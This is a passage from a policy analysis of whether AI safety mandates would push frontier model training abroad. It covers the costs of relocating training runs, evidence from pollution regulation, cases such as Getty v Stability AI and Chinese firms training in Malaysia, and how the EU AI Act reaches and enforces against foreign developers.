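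Some of these projects will be late or never open. Even those that open on time may draw much less power than the largest American sites, because the power drawn by the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continues, the largest site in January 2028 will draw about 3,000 MW, three times as much as Stargate UAE.

### Moving a run, a data centre or a company

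A developer can move fastest by starting its next training run at a site abroad that it already rents. It first has to stop whatever the chips there are doing, copy over its software and training data, and test the hardware for faults. Copying takes hours or days, and testing thousands of chips together might take a few weeks. Meanwhile, the developer can shift the foreign site's previous work, such as answering users, to its chips at home.

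A developer could also move a training run that is already under way. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and a record of recent corrections to them. The invented model's checkpoint is about 5.6 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in under ten minutes. If a law imposed a duty partway through training, the developer could take the unfinished model abroad and continue there.

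The main obstacle is finding enough free chips. The world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch's import data suggest that 18 percent of these, or 2.7 million, were outside the United States and China. The run in the table would need about 240,000 H100-equivalents for two months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest might be for rent at the right price, but many sites are small, and other customers have long contracts.

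AI developers already commonly rent computing power abroad for training. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A developer that leaves the United States may therefore still rent from an American company.

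Building new capacity abroad takes years because the steps depend on each other. The developer needs land, permits and a power supply before it can use the chips, and transformers and turbines also have waiting lists. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recount that OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. That same month, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI data centres in the EU. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals.

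A developer can train a model abroad without moving its headquarters or staff. It would need to move them only if the mandate also covered companies based in the country or people who direct training from there. Hundreds of specialists would then need visas, homes and a reason to go, and those who refused could join a competitor nearby. Moving only on paper can also be pointless for tax purposes, because the United States generally still taxes a company as American if its former shareholders own at least 80 percent of the foreign company that replaces it.

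### Could a developer spread one run over several sites?

A developer that can't find one foreign site large enough could combine several. In the usual method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. After each step, the sites exchange and average their corrections to the weights so the copies stay identical.

For the invented model, one set of corrections takes up as much space as the weights, 800 gigabytes. If the chips process 15 million tokens per step, the run has a million steps, and a run of 104 days leaves nine seconds for each:

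800 gigabytes ÷ 9 seconds ≈ 89 gigabytes per second ≈ 710 gigabits per second

Two sites would have to send each other that much data at every step of the run. An office connection of one gigabit per second would take almost two hours to send the data for a single step. A modern long-distance fibre cable carries many terabits per second, so a large cloud company could manage it. Distance is less of a problem than capacity, since light crosses 10,000 kilometres of fibre in about 50 milliseconds. However, adding chips shortens each step, so the link has to be faster.

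Frontier developers already train models across multiple data centres over private networks. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, using about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, released in 2025. Microsoft has since connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometres apart, to train models together. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry and cites Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. Where companies have named the locations, they are mostly within one country. A run spread over Malaysia, Norway and the UAE would need longer links and agreements with more governments, but it would use the same basic technique.

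Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for about 500 steps before exchanging corrections. This cut communication about 500-fold with little or no loss of quality, though they tested it only on small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. That took 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula. Covenant-72B, reported in early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. For now, a developer trying to avoid a mandate would need large sites and private links between them.

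### What would it cost to move a run?

Whether a move is worthwhile depends on how much delay it avoids. Take a developer that can train at home and accept a delay under a safety mandate, or train at a site it already rents abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW data centre brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, which can stand in for the rent. The other figures are invented:

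- The run uses 200 MW of chips for three months, which would cost $1.2 billion at home. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that is enough for about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Chips abroad cost 20 percent more, or $240 million extra for the run.
- Preparing the foreign site takes half a month, during which the developer pays another $240 million in rent. The model comes out half a month late as a result.
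- Security, travel and legal work cost $50 million.
- The developer finds other work for its chips at home, whether it moves the run or waits.
- The new model adds $500 million in profit for each month on sale. A delay loses that profit for good, because a competitor's model replaces it on a fixed date.
- The mandate applies only to training in the home country and costs nothing except the delay. The developer can sell a model trained abroad at home.

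Moving the run then costs $530 million directly and $250 million in lost profit, $780 million in total. A three-month delay under the mandate would cost $1.5 billion, almost twice as much. The two options cost the same when the mandate delays the model by about seven weeks. With p for the monthly profit in millions of dollars, the break-even point is:

break-even delay in months = 0.5 + 530 ÷ p

If the model adds only $100 million a month, moving makes sense only for a delay of almost six months or more. If it adds $2 billion a month, a delay of a little over three weeks is enough to justify moving. If the developer's chips at home stood idle during the run abroad, costing it $1.2 billion, the break-even delay in the original example would rise to about four months.

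Competition could either weaken or strengthen the incentive to move training abroad. If the mandate delayed every developer equally, each would lose fewer customers by waiting, so less profit would be at stake. But the first company to move its training abroad could release its model months before the others. A developer could shorten the delay by doing much of the required testing while the model trains.

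Building a site abroad to escape a single delay makes no financial sense. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE at $7.6 billion, and a developer that held a model back two years for such a site would lose $12 billion in profit. Building abroad could make sense for a company that expects the mandate to delay every future model and is going to build more data centres anyway. It would have to buy the chips wherever it built, so going abroad adds only the difference in cost between the two sites, which may be small if the foreign one opens just as soon. A developer that doubles its capacity every year has yet to build three quarters of what it will be using in two years. A mandate tied to the place of training would therefore most affect where developers build next.

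## Do companies move when rules tighten?

Companies sometimes move when rules tighten, but less often than they threaten to. Decades of research on pollution rules show that strict limits push some production abroad, mostly in a few industries. AI companies have trained models abroad, and at least one has changed its home country, after governments restricted their access to chips or investors. None is known to have moved to avoid having to show that its models are safe, but no government has yet imposed a requirement strict enough to test whether they would.

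### What happened to polluting industries

According to the pollution haven hypothesis, free trade lets dirty industries migrate to countries with weak environmental rules. In *Trade, Growth, and the Environment* (2004), the economists Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor distinguished this from a more modest claim, the pollution haven effect, which is that a country that tightens its rules will, all else equal, produce fewer dirty goods and import more of them. The effect can be real even if the hypothesis is false, because wages, skills and closeness to customers may matter more than the cost of pollution control. The modest claim is also the useful one for AI, since the issue is whether a mandate would move training that would otherwise have stayed.

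Early studies compared places with strict and lax pollution rules at a single point in time and often found no effect. But places with a lot of heavy industry also have the most pollution, so they tend to adopt the strictest rules, which can make strict rules appear to attract factories. Strictness is also hard to measure. Many studies use surveys of what factories spend on pollution control, and these surveys miss factories that have left the country. An industry that has lost its dirtiest plants can therefore look lightly regulated.

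Later studies follow the same places over many years and look for rules that apply to some factories but not to similar ones. The US Clean Air Act provides such a rule. Since the 1970s, the EPA has classified counties by whether their air meets national limits, and new plants in counties that fail must install more expensive equipment. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson, in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000), found that failing counties received 26 to 45 percent fewer new plants in the polluting industries they studied.

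That is a large effect, but a gap of a quarter between counties can arise without the country losing any new plants. Suppose two counties each expect 100 new plants, and a rule in the first pushes 15 of its plants into the second. The first county now gets 85 and the second 115, so the first gets 26 percent fewer than the second, even though it lost only 15 percent of its plants.

The measured effects across national borders are smaller. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examines American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution costs rose most, but these costs explained only about a tenth of the growth in trade in the average industry. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) follows American multinationals and finds that the Clean Air Act led those it regulated to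 increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. These firms did not favour poor countries, where rules were presumably weakest.

Two major reviews reached similar conclusions. Adam Jaffe and colleagues (1995) found little evidence that environmental rules had done much harm to the competitiveness of American manufacturing. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, found short-run losses of trade, jobs and plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but these losses were small compared with general changes in production.

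More recent work is divided. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) examined the emissions of 1,122 multinational companies by region and found no sign that the EU's carbon market had pushed emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. The carbon price was low for much of that time, and the EU gave free permits to industries it thought likely to leave. Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Exporting Pollution*, found that companies based in countries with strict environmental policies emitted more of their carbon dioxide in countries with weaker ones. Their worldwide emissions still fell, so the shift abroad only partly offset the effect of the strict policies.

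One narrow case closely fits the hypothesis. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply, Mexican recycling plants expanded, and the health of babies born near those plants got worse. The limit applied to the air around a smelter but placed no condition on the lead the smelter produced, so a company could have the same batteries recycled across the border and sell the lead to the same customers.

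### Is training more like a smelter or a steelworks?

The average effect is small partly because pollution control is cheap. Jaffe and colleagues cited an estimate of about 2 percent of production costs for American industry as a whole, though heavy polluters paid much more. Another reason is that many dirty industries are hard to move. *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, by Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005), found that industries with the highest pollution costs tended to have heavy products or expensive plants. Pollution costs had a bigger effect on imports in industries that could move easily.

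Training is unusually mobile for a business with such expensive equipment. The cost of a safety mandate could also be far above the range these studies cover. In the invented example from the previous section, a three-month delay cost the developer $1.5 billion, more than the $1.2 billion cost of the run itself. A mandate requiring only $25 million of testing and paperwork would add about 2 percent to the cost of that run, similar to the cost of an ordinary pollution rule.

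The pollution studies therefore give some reason to expect few companies to relocate because of a mandate that costs little to comply with. They offer much less reassurance about a mandate that delays a model for months, because averages from manufacturing don't cover rules that cost as much as what they regulate.

### The warning that AI will go elsewhere

AI companies argue that strict rules in one country won't stop a model from being built, because someone will build it where the rules are looser. They say the strict country then loses the investment, the engineers and any influence over how the work is done, while its citizens end up using the model anyway. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its response to a British government consultation on copyright and AI, warning of "regulatory arbitrage", the practice of choosing whichever country's rules suit a company best. The government's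 consultation paper had already said that unclear copyright law was keeping leading developers from training models in Britain.

In California, the dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 bill that came closer to a safety mandate than anything the state has enacted since. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and required developers to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, surveys critics' objections, including that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies and that fear of liability would stop developers from publishing their models. More than 140 machine-learning startups signed a letter against the bill from the startup investor Y Combinator. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener,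 that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

Wiener replied that Kwon's claim made no sense, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Wiener was right on the legal point. Kwon's claim is easier to defend as a prediction about founders, who might avoid a state that seems hostile to their industry even if leaving brings them no legal benefit.

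Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody knows whether it would have driven companies out of California. SB 53, the milder law that followed, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, but he gave a state law on schools and pupils' gender identity as the reason, and he supported SB 1047 a month later.

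At the national level, the same argument concerns China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri replies that abandoning rules gains a country little, because it will soon lose any lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that regulation need not slow companies down, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and regulated markets attract investment. As an example, Abiri says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD".

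The first part of this reply is reasonable, but it concerns countries, and companies decide whether to move. A lead of a few months may matter little for national security and still be worth more than a billion dollars to the developer that has it. If rivals catch up quickly, a delay may even hurt more, because the developer has less time to earn money from its model before the next one appears. Training could therefore leave a country even if its government fully accepts Abiri's argument.

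Abiri's second point is better supported for environmental rules than for AI. It draws on Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review, which found that regulation can encourage innovation in cleaner technology. But investment may flow to regulated markets because they are rich, and rich countries regulate more. The same problem distorted the results of the early pollution studies.

Market size should also affect how seriously a government takes a developer's threat to leave. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Britain lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and the United States' direct influence over the industry. A developer that stopped serving Britain would lose far fewer customers than one that left the EU, so Britain has more reason to fear that developers will leave. The paper nevertheless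 proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. A threat to leave is also more believable if another country has offered to host the developer, as Austria has with Anthropic.

### Getty Images and the training that happened abroad

In January 2023 the photo licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the model. Stability is an English company, but British copyright law covers only copying done in Britain. During the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training there and dropped the claim, according to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

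Getty still had a way to bring the training into the case. British law prohibits importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which includes an article that would have infringed copyright if it had been made in Britain. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were infringing copies, because Stability had made them available in Britain and training the model there would have been unlawful. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) described this as a novel attempt to get round the territorial limits of copyright. If the argument had succeeded, any model trained on unlicensed works could have infringed copyright when someone in Britain downloaded it.

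Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an article. But the weights had never contained a copy of Getty's pictures, and a product is not an infringing copy just because infringing copies were used to make it, as the law firm Sidley explains in *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. Getty won only a small part of its separate trade mark claim, which concerned imitations of its watermark in the generated images.

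The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December, saying the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the main issue there is whether an article has to store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. Getty abandoned its original claim about training, and winning the appeal would not revive it.

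The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the Stability AI case that AI companies can avoid British copyright law by training outside Britain. But the case is weak evidence that strict rules drive training away. Stable Diffusion grew out of research at German universities, and Stability gave two of the researchers access to a cluster of chips that it rented from Amazon. Training abroad protected the company, but nothing in this history suggests that it had planned to train in Britain and changed its mind because of copyright law.

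Getty had more success with its complaint that certain prompts made Stable Diffusion give British users images that infringed its copyright. Stability blocked those prompts, and Getty dropped this claim too, since it had largely got what it wanted. Stability thus changed its product for the British market, while its training stayed beyond the reach of British law.

A German court went further in 2026, in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, brought against the American music generator Suno. The Munich regional court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying songs for training in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court based its jurisdiction on German law about collecting societies. It then judged the training under American law, including some thirty pages on fair use. It also found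 that the model had memorised songs and therefore contained copies of them, contrary to the British court's view of Stable Diffusion.

This helps GEMA, but it would do little to prevent relocation. The Munich court enforced American copyright rules on training done in the United States, so a developer that trained in a country with looser copyright law could expect the court to apply that country's law. To hold such a developer to German standards, Germany would need its own rule on models sold there.

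### Chinese models from Malaysian data centres

Chinese companies provide the clearest example of training that moved because of a government restriction. The United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the limits to companies headquartered in China that buy chips elsewhere. These rules generally did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owned in a third country.

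The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. Sending it over the internet would have taken longer and might have attracted attention. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train a model and take it home. This was a serious project, but well short of the frontier. If each server held eight H100s, the whole set would have needed about four months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, at the rate used earlier for the invented model.

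Larger companies were also training models abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres, mostly under leases with foreign owners. The practice had grown since April, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions, was an exception and still trained in China.

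In these cases the companies moved their training abroad, but they and most of their staff and customers stayed in China. This let them use chips they could not buy at home. The training moved within months of a new restriction, which is consistent with the earlier estimate that a developer with rented capacity abroad can move its next run in weeks.

The Chinese companies went abroad for better hardware, to get around an American rule rather than a strict regulator at home. China's own rules for chatbots and other public AI services still applied to whatever they offered Chinese users, wherever they had trained it. A ban on buying the best chips also leaves a company no way to comply and carry on as before, whereas a safety mandate lets a developer train at home if it can satisfy the regulator. The Chinese example is thus closest to a mandate that a developer expects not to meet, or one so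 slow to satisfy that it amounts to a ban.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Butterfly Effect develops Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports. It was founded in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus ran largely on models built by others, including Anthropic's Claude, so Butterfly Effect had no frontier training to relocate.

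American restrictions probably had more to do with Manus's move to Singapore than Chinese ones did. Since January 2025 the United States had limited American investment in Chinese AI companies, and the Treasury was reportedly looking into a funding round for Manus led by the American firm Benchmark. A Singapore company could also deal more easily with American suppliers and customers. The plan worked at first, and in late December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

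Chinese authorities began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus shortly after it was announced, although Meta insisted that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). In spring 2026 Beijing blocked the sale on national security grounds. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). Later that month, the newspaper reported that early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and that Manus had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (*Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it was independent again and would delete some users'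 data from the months under Meta.

Moving to Singapore therefore gave Manus access to American money for about a year, but it did not end China's control over the company. Beijing undid the sale even though neither Manus nor its buyer was based in China at the time, presumably by using its leverage over investors and people it could still reach. Other governments may be less willing to use such methods. Still, the example should discourage developers that hope to escape their home government's control by incorporating elsewhere.

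### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He objected to the draft as over-regulation. Two days later, after European politicians reacted angrily, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

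This was a threat to withdraw the product from Europe, which would not have changed where the training took place. OpenAI did not carry out the threat. It opened an office in Dublin later that year and signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Developers have released some models later in the EU than elsewhere, but that is a much smaller step than leaving the market.

The remark may still have helped OpenAI. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as automatically high-risk, and the final Act does not treat them that way. How much the threat contributed is hard to tell, because other companies wanted the same thing and the French and German governments later pushed for lighter rules. Such a threat is easy to make, and legislators have difficulty judging whether the company means it.

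### What would flight from a safety mandate look like?

The Chinese cases suggest that training would move first. Threats to move the whole company are less convincing, partly because that is much harder and partly because it may not work, as Manus's case shows. A legislator who hears that a mandate will drive AI companies out of the country should ask whether the rule depends on where they train. If it does, the warning is plausible for any mandate that delays models by months. If the rule applies to sales instead, relocating would not avoid it, so companies would have to threaten to stop selling in the country.

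Few developers have left so far, but that is weak evidence that they would stay under stricter rules. Governments have tended to weaken or drop the rules that companies objected to most, as California did with SB 1047, and the rules that survive are ones the companies can live with. Pollution research has the same difficulty. The EU's carbon market drove out little industry, but the industries most likely to leave had received free permits. The record could therefore mean either that companies were bluffing or that legislators gave way before anyone had to leave.

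Relocation might also be hard to recognise. It would mostly show in where developers build next, and they already build abroad for other reasons, such as cheap power or foreign government funding. To isolate the mandate's effect, researchers would have to compare developers it covers with similar ones it does not, as Becker and Henderson did with counties. There are so few frontier developers that this comparison could miss even a large effect.

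## Can rules on selling a model reach how it was trained?

A government can make safe training a condition of selling a model, and the European Union already does this in part. A developer cannot avoid such a condition by training in another country. But to enforce it, officials would have to find out what happened in a foreign data centre months earlier, which is much harder than measuring an imported car's exhaust. The condition also does little to constrain a model that the developer never offers for sale.

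### Regulating the models people can use

Anderljung and colleagues feared that strict rules on frontier AI could backfire if developers moved to countries with looser ones. As a remedy, they suggested regulating which models people in a country can use, because few people would move abroad for a different model and companies want to sell to them where they live. They cited the California and Brussels effects, but gave the idea only a few sentences in a list of open questions.

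Elsewhere in the paper, they explain why such a rule might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release, when employees and paid testers may already be using it. Some developers may never release a model and instead sell what they make with it. To support licences for development, they point to American rules that apply long before any sale. The maker of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register and accept inspections.

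A company could escape rules on training by working abroad. To get early oversight without encouraging relocation, a government can allow a model to be sold in its market only if the developer trained it safely. The EU AI Act comes closest to this approach.

### When does the EU AI Act apply to a foreign developer?

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act applies its rules on general-purpose models to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even for free. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this scope, the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or the main duties of developers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

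A developer can place a model on the market by offering it as a download, through a cloud service, or inside its own chatbot, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains. The developer is also covered if it supplies the model to another company that offers it in Europe, unless the developer has clearly prohibited distribution and use there. A company that ignores that prohibition takes on the developer's duties.

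The Act covers models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained. Every example in the Commission's guidelines refers to the European market, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A developer that trains in Paris but sells only in Brazil is therefore not covered. The Act gives European developers no reason to move their training abroad, much as American emission rules gave carmakers in Detroit little reason to move their factories.

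The European Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main run starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. A Californian company planning a European launch may therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason. Before the launch, a foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and answers the Commission's questions.

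### Duties on the model and duties on its development

The table sorts the Act's main duties by subject. The last column is an assessment of how officials in Brussels could check each one. The duties on documentation and information for other companies, and the two related to copyright, apply to general-purpose models broadly. The rest apply only to those with systemic risk.

| Duty | What it concerns | How officials could check it |
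|---|---|---|
| Test the model, including by attacking it | Finished model | Repeat the tests |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Finished model | Compare the information with the model |
| Report serious incidents | Mainly the model in use | Compare with reports from users and victims |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Development, release and use | Test the model; use records for earlier steps |
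| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | Development and use | Records or a visit |
| Document training and testing | Development and finished model | Compare with logs and other records |
| Notify the Commission about training compute | Development | Records, with the model's size as a clue |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Development | Read the policy; use records to see if the developer followed it |
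| Publish a summary of the training content | Development | Compare with records and text the model has memorised |

The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, but the Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main training run and expects the developer to assess risks continuously from then on. The two positions are consistent if a developer must show that it managed the risks during training only if it sells the model in Europe. Orrick noted that the Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

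On this reading, a developer can train a model with few precautions and decide whether to sell it in Europe after seeing the results. A stricter mandate could ban European sales of any model trained without prior approval. Developers who skipped approval would then lose those sales, but they could still train the model.

### Copyright rules for training done abroad

The AI Act's most direct attempt to regulate training abroad concerns copyright. EU law lets companies copy publicly available works for data analysis, including AI training, unless the copyright holder has reserved its rights, for instance with a machine-readable notice on its website. Article 53 of the Act requires developers to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Under Recital 106, a developer that sells in the EU should meet this duty wherever the copying took place. The aim is to stop developers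 from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules.

Suppose a developer in Texas trains on articles from a French newspaper that has reserved its rights, and an American court would consider this fair use. The newspaper would have trouble suing in France, because French copyright law covers copying in France. Getty ran into the same problem in London. But the European Commission could still fine the developer for selling the model in Europe without an adequate copyright policy. Having such a policy is a condition for selling there, so the breach occurs in Europe even though the copying did not.

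Lawyers disagree about whether this works. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, calls the reach of the copyright provisions one of the most prominent issues in the field. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes a conflict between the recital and the principle that copyright law stops at the border. A recital explains a law but is not itself binding. Article 53 itself mentions only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, so a developer could argue that its policy need not cover copying in Texas because EU copyright law does not.

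A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would leave the duty with little effect on most frontier developers. Even so, requiring a policy is weaker than forbidding the copying. Training is also hard to undo. For models on sale before August 2025, the Commission does not require retraining where that is impossible. A carmaker can fit a catalytic converter to its next shipment, but a developer that used the wrong data may have to repeat a training run costing over a billion dollars.

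### What can the Commission do to a developer?

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU. The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for AI products made by the developer of the underlying model. A developer that sells its own chatbot therefore deals mainly with the AI Office instead of 27 national regulators.

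If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the weights, the source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. This makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to detect emissions tests.

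The Commission can restrict sales of a model or recall it. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have fined a developer or blocked a model, though four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case.

The maximum fine for a large developer, 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, is about 11 days of sales. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue it comes to $1.5 billion, the same as the cost of a three-month delay in the earlier invented example, so the fine alone might not persuade a developer to wait. Losing the market could cost more. If a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from Europe, being shut out costs it as much revenue as the maximum fine after 55 days:

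0.03 ÷ 0.2 = 0.15 years ≈ 55 days

The comparison is rough, because a developer that stops serving Europe also saves the cost of running the model there. But it suggests that the EU's leverage over large developers comes more from market access than from fines.

### How could a regulator check training abroad?

Officials can measure a car's exhaust at the port, but tests of a finished model reveal little about how the developer trained it. If a model recites pages of a novel, the novel was probably in the training data. If it gives a novice good instructions for making a weapon, the developer's safeguards are inadequate. But such tests cannot show whether anyone assessed the risks before training began or protected the weights.

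Training compute is difficult to verify too, even with the weights in hand. An examiner could count the 400 billion weights of the invented model from the opening section, but not the 15 trillion tokens behind them. Had the developer used only 4 trillion tokens, the file would be the same size, but the training compute would fall below the EU's threshold:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

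The examiner could guess the number of tokens from how well the model performs, but better data and better methods also improve performance.

Records can fill some of these gaps. Training software logs a run's progress, cloud companies send invoices and power companies measure consumption. To hide a run, a developer would have to make all of these records agree, including the ones that other companies keep. Examiners with the training data and enough chips could also repeat a short stretch of a declared run between two saved checkpoints and compare the results. This would help confirm the developer's account of that run, but it would not uncover a run the developer had kept secret.

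Somebody has to visit the site to check anything that leaves no reliable record. The Act's chapter on models provides for requests for documents and technical access, including access to the servers that host a model, but not for entering a data centre where training takes place. Even if it did, European officials would need the host country's consent to inspect one in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

Rules on medicines are a closer precedent than rules on cars. Under American law, a company may not sell a drug made in breach of good manufacturing practice, even if every pill passes a chemical test. The same ban applies if the factory, in any country, refuses or delays an inspection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot force a plant in India to admit its inspectors, but it can turn away the plant's products at the border.

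The system can fail for years. The Indian drug maker Ranbaxy gave the FDA false data about its medicines, and a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, reported this in 2005. The FDA blocked imports from two Ranbaxy plants in 2008, and the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 as part of a $500 million settlement. Inspections and an insider's report that the records were false both mattered.

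A similar rule for AI would make inspection of training sites a condition of sale. It would be easier to run in one respect, because there are far fewer frontier developers than drug factories. But the standards for safe training are still unsettled, whereas drug inspectors know what a clean production line looks like. Governments may also be reluctant to let foreign officials into data centres they regard as strategic assets.

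### Would trade law allow it?

Trade rules have long restricted conditions on how a product is made more than conditions on the product itself. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught with nets that killed many dolphins, reasoning that the fishing method did not change the tuna. The panel's report never became binding, but for years its reasoning was the standard argument against import rules based on production methods.

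A later dispute, over shrimp, made such rules easier to defend. The United States refused shrimp from countries whose fleets did not use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a condition could fall under an exception for conserving natural resources. The United States still lost, because it had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It then agreed to accept other methods that were equally effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rule.

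A rule on AI training would probably rely on the exception for protecting human life or health. By analogy with the shrimp case, the EU could defend the rule more easily if it applied it equally to the French developer Mistral and to OpenAI, and accepted any precautions that achieved the same level of safety. The AI Act already leaves developers some choice of method, since they can comply without following the code of practice.

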